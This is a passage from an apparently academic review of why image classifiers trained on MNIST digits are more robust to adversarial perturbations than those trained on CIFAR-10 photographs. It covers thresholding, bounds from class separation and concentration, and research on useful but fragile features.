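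Thresholding accounts for this result too. The binarised digits needed a contrast factor of 0.821 to reach a distance of 7.12, which put their pixels at about 0.09 and 0.91. An attack with ε = 0.3 can't move any of these pixels across 0.5, because they are 0.41 away from it, but it can move grey pixels in the smoothed digits across. Vulnerability here depends on how many pixels the attacker can push past a useful threshold, which an average distance between images does not measure.

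### Attacks that concentrate on a few pixels

A threshold protects against an attacker who changes every pixel a little, but an L2 attacker can make large changes to a few pixels. Moving a pure black or white pixel to the threshold takes a change of 0.5, so moving k such pixels takes an L2 change of 0.5√k. An L2 limit of 1.5 is therefore enough to flip nine pixels, and more if some are already grey. A sparse attacker, who is limited in how many pixels they can change, can flip each chosen pixel completely.

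*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* measured the effect on five classifiers. Two of them use ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), which learns a model of how each digit looks and chooses the digit whose model best fits the image.

| MNIST classifier | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L2, ε = 1.5 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Network with binarised input | 64% | 3% | 38% |
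| Adversarially trained network (L∞) | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS with binarised input | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Binarising the input greatly increased L∞ robustness in both pairs and reduced L2 robustness. For ABS, accuracy under the L2 attack fell by half. The binarised version also had a small adjustment for each class, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change. Sparse attacks did not become more effective after binarisation. They were most effective against the adversarially trained network, where a median of four changed pixels was enough, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

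Gradient-based attacks can miss this weakness. An iterative L2 attack left the adversarially trained network with 88% accuracy, but an attack that used only the network's answers reduced it to 37%. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) attributes the difference to thresholds produced by adversarial training. The loss jumps when pixels cross these thresholds, and between jumps the gradient gives the attacker little guidance. Similarly, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that MNIST networks with more threshold filters tended to be more vulnerable to gradient-free L1 and L2 attacks (the L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixels).

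A threshold can also make a network insensitive to changes that should alter its prediction. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) altered digits by less than about 0.5 per pixel so that people read them as a different digit. Binarisation made each altered image identical to the original, so the network still predicted the original digit with high confidence. High robust accuracy at such large perturbation budgets does not always mean that the network classifies digits as people do.

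Ordinarily trained digit networks are still more robust than ordinarily trained object networks under L2 attacks. In the nearly matching pair of networks described earlier, the average L2 change needed to fool the network was eight times as large for MNIST as for CIFAR-10. Thresholds can't explain that difference, because they don't help against L2 attacks and ordinary training largely fails to produce effective thresholds.

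## How far apart and how spread out the classes are

Thresholds don't explain the L2 gap between digit and object networks. Another possible cause is how the classes are arranged. If photographs of cats and dogs are closer together than 3s and 8s, or if each class of photographs is more spread out in the space of possible images, even the best classifier might not resist attacks well.

The distance between classes and the spread within them both limit how robust any classifier can be. Measurements on the two datasets put that limit far above the robustness that networks reach, so neither property directly explains why CIFAR-10 networks fail under such small perturbations. However, the measurements come from finite samples, and even if a more robust classifier exists, it may be very hard to learn.

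### A small step from a large region

The ε-expansion of a set of points is the set plus every point within a distance ε of it. On a globe, expanding the southern hemisphere by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees of latitude) raises its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. On a sphere in 784 dimensions, expanding a half-sphere by the same amount covers at least 98.7% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, it leaves less than one part in seven million of the surface uncovered.

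This happens because each coordinate of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere is usually tiny. With a radius of 1 and 784 dimensions, the typical size is 1/√784 ≈ 0.036, so nearly every point lies within 0.1 of the equator. By the isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem in geometry, no other set covering half the sphere grows more slowly than a half-sphere when expanded.

A classifier divides the space into one region per class, and at most one class can occupy more than half of the space. For any other class, the rest of the space is at least half of the total, and almost every point is within a small step of it. So nearly every point the classifier assigns to that class is close to a point it assigns to another class.

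### The density ceiling

Real images do not fill the space evenly, so they could all lie in the small part that the expansion misses. Shafahi and colleagues account for this with a density ceiling, U_c, the highest value of the probability density of class c. Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 lie in a cube of volume 1, so U_c is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube and 100 for a class spread evenly over a hundredth of it.

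If the safe part of the cube has volume T, it can hold at most a share U_c · T of the class. For a class that owns at most half the cube, their inequality for L2 attacks gives

P(misclassified or open to attack within ε) ≥ 1 − U_c · T(ε), with T(ε) = 1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Shafahi and colleagues also give a simplified version that subtracts U_c · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε) from 1. Its exponent is twice what their inequality implies, so the figures below use Φ directly.

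| L2 budget ε | T(ε) | The bound says nothing if U_c exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.000085 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 0.00000027 | 3.7 million |
| 10 | 10⁻¹³⁸ | 10¹³⁸ |

The ceilings in the last column are large, but estimates of U_c for real images are larger. Suppose that a class used only half the range of each pixel value, with no other restriction. Its density would be 2ⁿ, which is about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST image and 10⁹²⁵ for a CIFAR-10 image. The bound would then be uninformative below an L2 budget of about 13 for MNIST and 26 for CIFAR-10. A typical digit has an L2 length of about 9.4, so an attacker with a budget of 13 could erase it. A budget of about 14 is enough to turn a typical CIFAR-10 photograph uniform grey.

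Real classes are far more concentrated than in this example. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, and the corners of MNIST images are nearly always black. If the images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, the density is infinite and the bound fails. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each pixel, which gives the images a positive volume. But with noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, the density could still be as high as 5ⁿ.

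For L∞ attacks, the right-hand side of the bound is the same, but ε can't sensibly exceed 0.5. The bound is therefore informative only when U_c is below 9.5, however many dimensions the images have. This limit is somewhat higher for a class that occupies little of the cube. If the class occupies a tenth, the bound at ε = 0.3 is informative up to U_c ≈ 48, which is still far too low for images.

A better proof could not fully remove this weakness, because some sets do expand this little. The half of the cube where the first pixel is below 0.5, when expanded by ε under L∞, covers only 0.5 + ε of the cube in any number of dimensions. The one-pixel dataset of Ding and colleagues in the previous section has this boundary, and its perfect classifier has a robust error of only 2ε.

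### Enlarged digits against photographs

Shafahi and colleagues compared networks trained on 56 × 56 digits (3,136 pixel values) with networks trained on CIFAR-10 (3,072). Both datasets have ten classes. Under L2 attacks, the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers concluded that the spread of the images affects vulnerability more than the number of dimensions does. They argued that photographs vary in more complex ways than digits, which lowers U_c and worsens the limit on robustness.

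The comparison rules out the number of pixel values as the main cause. It is much weaker evidence that the cause is U_c, the ceiling on a class's density, because Shafahi and colleagues did not measure U_c for either dataset. U_c is infinite for enlarged digits, because of the copied pixels, and probably so large for photographs that the bound is vacuous at every attack budget tested. A lower U_c makes attacks unavoidable only once it is low enough for the bound to apply, and there is no evidence that U_c for CIFAR-10 is close to that low.

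They also point out that the adversarially trained digit networks switch abruptly from robust to vulnerable as the perturbation budget grows, as the theorem predicts for classifiers at the limit. A network well below the limit would also switch abruptly if most images lay at similar distances from its decision boundaries.

The comparison also did not control for the other differences between digits and photographs. Greater variety within a class may well make CIFAR-10 harder, but it could do so by making robust classifiers harder to learn, without changing how robust the best possible classifier would be. Shafahi and colleagues say that the exact limits for real image distributions are impossible to know.

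### The smallest distance between two classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, instead measured how close the classes come to each other. They searched for the smallest L∞ distance between any two images with different labels, first within each training set and then between test and training images. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet.

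The last column of the table is half the smallest distance in the training set. An attacker with a budget up to that size can't move two training images with different labels to the same point.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Safe budget for the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
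| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

The training figure for SVHN leaves out three of 73,257 images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture. The ImageNet subset needed a similar small correction.

Yang and colleagues proved that separation of this kind guarantees that a robust classifier exists. Suppose every two classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An image from class y starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. An attack of size less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The classifier's score also changes slowly around every image, at a rate of at most 1/r, so a neural network could plausibly imitate it.

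MNIST's classes are 3.5 times as far apart as CIFAR-10's by this measure. That difference is not negligible, but it is smaller than the fivefold to eighteenfold gaps between ordinarily trained networks. In both datasets, the classes are still well separated at the budgets where networks fail. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is about 80% of MNIST's safe budget, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is only about 30% of CIFAR-10's. Relative to the usual budgets, CIFAR-10's classes are therefore better separated than MNIST's, yet adversarial training does much worse on CIFAR-10.

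The L∞ distance between two images is their largest difference at any single pixel, so one pixel is enough to make it large. An MNIST 4 and 9 may differ only in a few pixels at the top, but if one of those pixels is black in one image and white in the other, the distance is 1. The large distance for MNIST is thus partly another effect of its nearly black-and-white pixels. Ding and colleagues also found, using altered digits, that robust accuracy can differ widely between datasets even when an average L2 distance between classes is the same.

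### Pairs of images that no classifier gets right

The smallest distance depends on a single pair of images. Finding the lowest possible error rate requires knowing how many pairs are too close. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) calculated this rate for two classes in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*.

If a 3 and a 7 lie within 2ε of each other, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. A classifier gives only one answer there, so it gets at least one of the two images wrong. Now link every such pair, and choose as many links as possible so that no image appears twice. If there are k images per class and the best choice contains m links, every classifier makes at least m errors among the 2k images:

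lowest possible robust error = m / 2k

For example, with 2,000 images per class and 400 links, the lowest possible error is 400/4,000 = 10%. Some classifier always achieves this error on the sample, so the bound can't be improved. The name "optimal transport" comes from the general form of the argument, which finds the way to move one class onto the other with the smallest share moved farther than 2ε.

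Bhagoji and colleagues applied this to 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7, which are cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They also trained networks adversarially on the same tasks, using a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

Under L∞, the lowest possible error was almost always zero until the budget ε reached 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. Under L2, this minimum rose with the budget, but the trained networks' error exceeded it by a growing margin. Adversarial training stopped working beyond an L2 budget of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

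Reducing every classifier to guessing took a much larger L2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, the opposite of what one would expect if class separation explained the gap. Part of the difference comes from image size, because CIFAR-10 images have four times as many values and L2 distances grow with the square root of that number. But the attacker's L2 budget is measured in the same units, and training still broke down first on CIFAR-10.

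Two classes leave out some of the attacker's options. Suppose that three equally common images belong to three different classes, and that the attacker can move any two of them to a common point. If no point is within reach of all three, the best classifier answers at random between the two possible classes and is right half the time. If all three can reach the same point, it is right only a third of the time. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, handle such cases by listing every group of images from different classes that can meet at one point. They then solve

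maximise Σ pᵢqᵢ, with qᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ qᵢ ≤ 1 within every group

where pᵢ is the probability of image i and qᵢ is the chance that the classifier gets it right under attack. The list of groups can be enormous, but leaving out the larger groups usually changed the answer little at practical budgets.

Dai and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks fall much further short of the best possible classifier when there are more than two classes, so the extra conflicts between classes do not close the gap. These bounds are all on classification error, but networks train on cross-entropy loss. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to such losses.

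### How little a region of errors can grow

Another line of work returns to the expansion argument but replaces assumptions about density with measurements. Every classifier that makes mistakes has an error region, the set of images it gets wrong. An attacker succeeds on any image within ε of that region. The lowest robust error for a classifier with a clean error of at least α is therefore

h(α, ε) = the smallest share of images in the ε-expansion of any region that holds at least a share α

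If h is large even for small α and ε, the distribution is called concentrated, and any imperfect classifier is vulnerable.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for regions that grow as little as possible. For L∞ attacks, they grouped the most densely packed images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, used a simpler error region made up of everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as all images for which some weighted sum of the pixels is low. Flat boundaries are optimal for some bell-shaped distributions, and the distance from an image to the boundary has an exact formula, the same one used for a linear classifier.

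The table compares these regions with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Classifier or error region | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarially trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| | Mahloujifar and colleagues | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| | Prescott and colleagues | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarially trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |
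| | Mahloujifar and colleagues | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| | Prescott and colleagues | 5.22% | 6.28% |

Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the MNIST network was close to the limit and the CIFAR-10 network was far from it. A better search by Prescott and colleagues found a region that barely grows on either dataset, which removes that contrast as a possible explanation for part of the gap. Each estimate shows only that a region at least this good exists, so an even better search could lower the figures but not raise them.

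Concentration doesn't explain the errors under L2 attacks either. On MNIST, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that grows from 1.08% to 2.12% of the data at an L2 budget of 1.5, while the error of the best network they compared it with rose from 1% to 20%. On CIFAR-10, a region covering 5.14% of the data grew to only 5.83% at a budget of 0.49.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that these calculations ignore the labels. Shuffling all the labels would not change h, although it would make the task much harder to learn. They illustrate the problem with two classes that have bell-shaped distributions on either side of a boundary. The error region that grows least lies far out on one side, where every image clearly belongs to its class. No sensible training method would produce a classifier that fails only on the easiest images,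 though one is possible in principle.

They therefore consider only error regions made up of ambiguous images. Several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and for an image with official label c the uncertainty is

1 − (share who chose c) + (share who chose the most popular other label)

If six people out of ten see a cat, four see a dog, and the official label is cat, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8. A clear picture scores 0 if its label is right and 2 if its label is wrong. The best networks' mistakes were concentrated on images with high scores. When Zhang and Evans required the error region to be about as ambiguous as those mistakes, the estimated robustness limit for CIFAR-10 fell well below earlier estimates.

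This limit is a more realistic target for current methods, but it no longer applies to every classifier, only to those whose mistakes are of a certain kind. It suggests one way the datasets could differ, because ambiguous pictures are probably more common among tiny photographs than among handwritten digits. Testing that would require the same calculation on MNIST, with labels from several people for each digit.

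### Label sharpness and intrinsic dimension

If a simple property of a dataset predicted how vulnerable its networks will be, one could compare many datasets without computing any limits. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, tested such a property, which they call label sharpness. For images xⱼ with labels yⱼ of 0 or 1, it is

K = max over all pairs of |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖₂

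The numerator of K is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match, so K is one divided by the smallest L2 distance between images from different classes in a sample of 1,000. With sharp labels, two very similar images can belong to different classes.

Konz and Mazurowski measured K for seven medical datasets, including brain scans and chest X-rays, and for ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST. K was typically about 0.00025 for the medical datasets and 0.0001 for the others. This makes sense because a small tumour changes a scan's label without changing much else in the picture. The two researchers then trained six architectures on two-class tasks from each dataset, with 500 to 1,750 training images, and attacked the trained models with FGSM.

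Attacks raised the loss more on datasets with sharper labels. The correlation between label sharpness (K) and the rise in loss ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 across architectures at ε = 1/255, and from 0.18 to 0.58 at 8/255. With eleven datasets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level, and only 8 of the 24 correlations do. The pooled correlations could also come largely from the contrast between medical and other images, which differ in much more than label sharpness.

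Skin photographs were a small further test. Their K is near the top of the range for non-medical images, so networks trained on them should be somewhat less robust than those trained on ordinary photographs and more robust than those trained on scans. This was true for some architectures, but for others the results were close to those for ordinary photographs.

The theory behind label sharpness does not fully account for adversarial attacks. Konz and Mazurowski prove that, with enough data, a network's output changes between real images about as steeply as the labels do, and they use that steepness to predict the effect of attacks. But an attack moves an image away from the real ones, in directions where the training data do not constrain the network. For example, enlarging digits by copying pixels makes ordinary networks much easier to fool, even though the relation between images and labels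 stays the same.

Their other measure, intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent ways in which images vary. It can be estimated from the distances between neighbouring images. On a flat surface, doubling the radius of a circle around a point captures four times as many neighbours. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius captures 1,024 times as many. If Tⱼ(x) is the distance from image x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

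d = 1 / average of log( Tₖ(x) / Tⱼ(x) ), over all images x and all j below k

with k = 20. When d is high, the twentieth neighbour is hardly further away than the first, so the logarithms are small. Konz and Mazurowski found that a higher d goes with a larger error on clean test images. Their prediction about attacks does not involve d, but d does affect how far one can trust distances measured in a sample.

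### What a sample of images can show

Critics can reasonably object that the theorems and measurements are weak evidence about natural images. The theorems require densities far below those of real images. The measurements come from a few thousand or tens of thousands of images, and two classes that look well separated in a sample may be much closer in the full distribution.

The second problem gets worse as the intrinsic dimension d increases. The typical distance from an image to its nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d) as the number of images N grows, so halving the distance takes 2ᵈ times as many images. That is about a thousand times as many for d = 10 and 34 million times as many for d = 25. Photographs probably have a higher intrinsic dimension than digits, since more directions are needed to account for most of their variance. The measured separation of CIFAR-10 may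 therefore be more misleading than that of MNIST, and collecting more photographs would hardly reveal this.

Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't prove that a perfect classifier exists for the full distribution, but argue that very close pairs of images from different classes must be rare, because none appear between the test and training sets. This is a fair answer for robust accuracy on those test images, which is what researchers report. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) points to separate evidence from human vision. People supply the labels, and small changes to the pixels rarely alter what they see. For budgets like 8/255, a classifier that is both accurate and robust therefore almost certainly exists.

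A network may not be able to learn it from 50,000 images, however. Prach and Lampert construct a family of tasks in which all but one of the features are large, with values of −1 or +1, and together determine the label through an arbitrary rule. The remaining feature is tiny, but its sign always equals the label. A linear classifier that uses only the tiny feature is perfectly accurate, but an attacker can erase that feature with a very small change. A robust classifier has to learn the rule for the large features.

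With 50,000 examples, 23 features are enough to make this impossible. The 22 large features have about 4.2 million combinations, and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. The learner has no information about the rule for the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over the possible rules, is below 51%. Every task in the family still has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.

Prach and Lampert also prove a guarantee in the other direction. If some classifier withstands L∞ changes of size δ on images with n pixel values, then 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉ⁿ examples are enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% robust accuracy at a budget of δ/2, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the safe budgets measured by Yang and colleagues held for the full distributions, the bound would be about 10³⁷⁶ examples for MNIST and 10³⁰⁷⁴ for CIFAR-10. Real learning needs far fewer, because images have far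 fewer independent ways to vary than they have pixels. But smaller distances between classes and more ways to vary both raise the number of examples needed, and photographs probably have both. The spread of the classes could therefore make CIFAR-10 networks less robust by increasing the number of examples they need, even if the best possible classifier is nearly perfect on both datasets.

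## Fragile patterns that help classification

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real photographs contain many patterns like the tiny feature in Prach and Lampert's tasks. People don't notice these patterns, but the patterns help predict the label, so a network learns to use them during ordinary training. An attacker can then fool the network by reversing them.

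CIFAR-10 networks could be easier to fool because photographs contain more fragile patterns than digits do. Experiments support the claim that networks learn such patterns from photographs. Digit images also contain some, but ordinary digit networks seem to leave many of them unused.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is **useful** if it correlates with the label:

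E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is **robustly useful** if it still correlates with the label after the most damaging change that the budget allows:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose one pixel has the value 0.5 + 0.2y and another has the value 0.5 + 0.01y. The scaled features (x₁ − 0.5)/0.2 and (x₂ − 0.5)/0.01 both equal y, so they are equally useful. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.03 can lower y · f to 0.17/0.2 = 0.85 for the first feature and to −0.02/0.01 = −2 for the second, which then indicates the wrong class.

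With a budget of 0.25, the first feature would also be non-robust, at −0.05/0.2 = −0.25. Whether a feature counts as fragile therefore depends on the budget, which makes it harder to compare datasets that researchers usually attack at different budgets.

Ordinary training has no reason to prefer the first pixel to the second, but adversarial training does.

### A training set without the fragile features

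Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from CIFAR-10 and then train in the ordinary way. They built the new training set in four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5. Its last layer before the output gives a list of activations g(x), which are the features this robust network uses.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
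3. Adjust the pixels of the starting image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its activations close to g(x).
4. Give the resulting image the label y.

The starting image has no connection with the label y, so only the features that the robust network uses should help to predict y. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. The table gives their 2019 results on the original test images.

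| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | L2, ε = 0.25 | L2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4% to 48% at the smaller budget. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset. However, making the new images required an adversarially trained network, so the experiment does not show that robustness is possible without adversarial training.

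The rebuilt images also help much less against larger changes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with L∞ attacks. At 3/255, the network trained on rebuilt images kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for an adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%. This doesn't contradict the 2019 results, because an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the largest budget in the table.

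### Attacked images with the attack's labels

The second construction instead leaves only the fragile features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image and chose a wrong class t. They altered the image with 100 steps of PGD, within an L2 budget of 0.5, to make an ordinary network classify it as t. They then labelled the altered image t, so a picture of a frog might carry the label "horse". To a person, the new training set looks completely mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

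They chose the wrong class in two ways. With random targets, the visible object was unrelated to the label, and the new network reached 63.3% accuracy. With fixed targets, every class received the label of the next class in the list, so frogs were always labeled as horses and horses as ships. A network that learned from the visible objects would get nearly every test image wrong, but the new network still reached 43.7%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. Crawford and colleagues got similar results in 2026, with 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones.

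Ilyas and colleagues also made the attacked images with an adversarially trained network, which should have few fragile features to exploit. The new network's accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. In the fixed case, it had mostly learned the visible objects and gave the shifted label for 65.5% of the test images.

### What relabelling can measure

A linear example shows that the two versions test different things. Take two classes and a classifier that answers with the sign of w·x, where w = Σ yₖxₖ over N training images. One step of gradient training from zero weights produces a classifier of this kind. Under an L2 budget, the best way to push an image towards label t is to add εt · w/‖w‖. A second classifier, trained in the same way on the attacked images and their new labels, has the weights

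w′ = Σ tₙ(xₙ + εtₙ · w/‖w‖) = Σ tₙxₙ + Nε · w/‖w‖

The perturbations add up in the direction of w because tₙ² = 1. With random targets, the images themselves mostly cancel out. For 50,000 images of L2 length 30, which is typical of CIFAR-10, and ε = 0.5, the image term has a length of about 6,700 and the perturbation term a length of 25,000. The second classifier is therefore close to the first. This happens even if the perturbations are too small to fool the first classifier, so success with random targets doesn't require a fragile feature.

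With fixed targets, t = −y and the first term is exactly −w. The result is

w′ = (Nε/‖w‖ − 1) · w

These weights point in the right direction only if ε is larger than ‖w‖/N. The attack also reverses the first classifier's average score at this budget, since the score averages ‖w‖²/N in favour of the correct class and the attack lowers it by ε‖w‖. Success with fixed targets therefore requires a fragile feature, at least in this example. The 43.7% on CIFAR-10 is stronger evidence than the 63.3%, even though it is lower.

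Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove related results for networks with one very wide hidden layer and two classes. A gradient-based perturbation points roughly along a weighted sum of all the training images, with opposite signs for the two classes, so one perturbation can carry information about the whole training set. A network trained on the mislabelled images and one trained on clean images classify an input the same way if it is far enough from both networks' decision boundaries and simplified versions of the two networks agree on it. More pixels and larger perturbations make these conditions easier to meet.

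The theorem holds for any distribution of images, so successful relabelling on a dataset is only weak evidence that the dataset has unusually many fragile features.

### Attacks that exploit quirks of one network

Fragile features of the data can't explain every adversarial example. Crawford and colleagues separate attacks that use such features from what they call adversarial bugs, which exploit the quirks of one network. Networks trained from different random starting weights usually learn similar features, so an attack on a shared feature should affect all of them, while a bug should affect only the network it targets.

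The score for each successful attack is the change that the perturbation causes in the average output of four other networks, divided by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the other networks classify the attacked image as a different kind of object, and a score near 0 means that their output barely changes. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

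| L∞ budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Many of the successful attacks at the smallest budgets are bugs, but almost none of those at 8/255 are for the ordinary network. The score also agrees with the relabelling test. When Crawford and colleagues designed perturbations that would not affect the other networks, training on the relabelled images gave 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. About 86% of those perturbations also stopped working after small random crops, rotations and colour changes, while about 95% of ordinary PGD perturbations still worked.

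The same score helps explain why the rebuilt training images gave so little robustness at 8/255. More than 90% of the successful attacks at that budget scored above 0.1, which suggests that fragile features, not bugs, were responsible. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had gone back to using such features. In their view, robust features are themselves built from many fragile ones, and the training set alone does not determine which of them a network will use. This weakens the claim that fragility is a property of the dataset, because a network can learn different features from the same images when it is trained differently.

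### Features that share directions

A network may also be fragile because of how it stores features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

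Because the features overlap, activating one also slightly activates others. Normally this interference is small, and the network can suppress it with a threshold. But an attacker can make the interference add up by changing many features slightly. For example, if 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by only 0.05 raises the target by 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25.

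Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units. When features appeared less often in the data, the networks packed more of them into the same space and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced this overlap. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces overlap, not whether overlap makes networks easier to attack. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of normally trained ones, which is indirect evidence that suggests less overlap.

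This account can also explain the relabelling result. If an attack works by activating many real features that overlap with the target, its perturbation contains traces of patterns that other networks can learn from.

Superposition could link the dataset to vulnerability when the architecture is fixed. Recognising objects in photographs probably takes more features than recognising digits, so the same network would have to pack them more tightly. Gorton and Lewis used only artificial data and ImageNet, so this is a guess for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

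### Does MNIST contain fewer fragile features?

No published measurement seems to answer this directly. Kumano and colleagues trained networks on mislabelled adversarial images and report accuracies of 92% on MNIST, 54% on Fashion-MNIST and 77% on CIFAR-10, so perturbations of digits also carry information about the classes.

These accuracies don't show which dataset contains more fragile features. Digits are so easy to classify that a crude pattern learned from the perturbations could give a high score. The result also depends on the perturbation budget, since a large perturbation can include visible parts of strokes. A fair comparison would use fixed targets and several matching budgets on both datasets.

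Simple or greyscale images also contain fragile features. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Accuracy, averaged over classes, was 59.24% on PathMNIST (tissue samples), where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), where guessing gives 50%.

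The results on medical images also show that networks learn fragile features because these features help them classify clean images. Adversarial training, which discourages the use of fragile features, lowered clean accuracy on PathMNIST from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when the researchers added noise, blur and other distortions to the test images, the adversarially trained network reached 45.78% accuracy, compared with 24.89% for the network without adversarial training.

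Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, measured how accurate individual features of MNIST and CIFAR-10 were on their own, with and without an FGSM attack. To separate the features, they relied on the fact that extremely wide networks trained in small steps behave like kernel regression, a simpler method whose prediction is exactly a sum of separate features. On both datasets, the features that training fits first tended to be robust, and many of the later ones were useful but fragile. The number of fragile features is not comparable between the two datasets because they used all ten digits but only cars and planes from CIFAR-10.

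Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ change needed to alter the features that several networks share. For ordinarily trained networks, this change averaged 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.021 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. This difference is much smaller than the gap between CIFAR-10 and MNIST, even though SVHN shows the same ten digits as MNIST. The networks were a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18, so part of the difference could come from architecture. Still, fragile features seem to depend heavily on how the digits appear in the images.

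### Which spatial frequencies the networks use

The closest comparison of MNIST and CIFAR-10 concerns spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues split images into wave patterns with the discrete cosine transform. They restricted changes to one small band of frequencies at a time and used a version of DeepFool to find the smallest L2 change that altered a network's answer.

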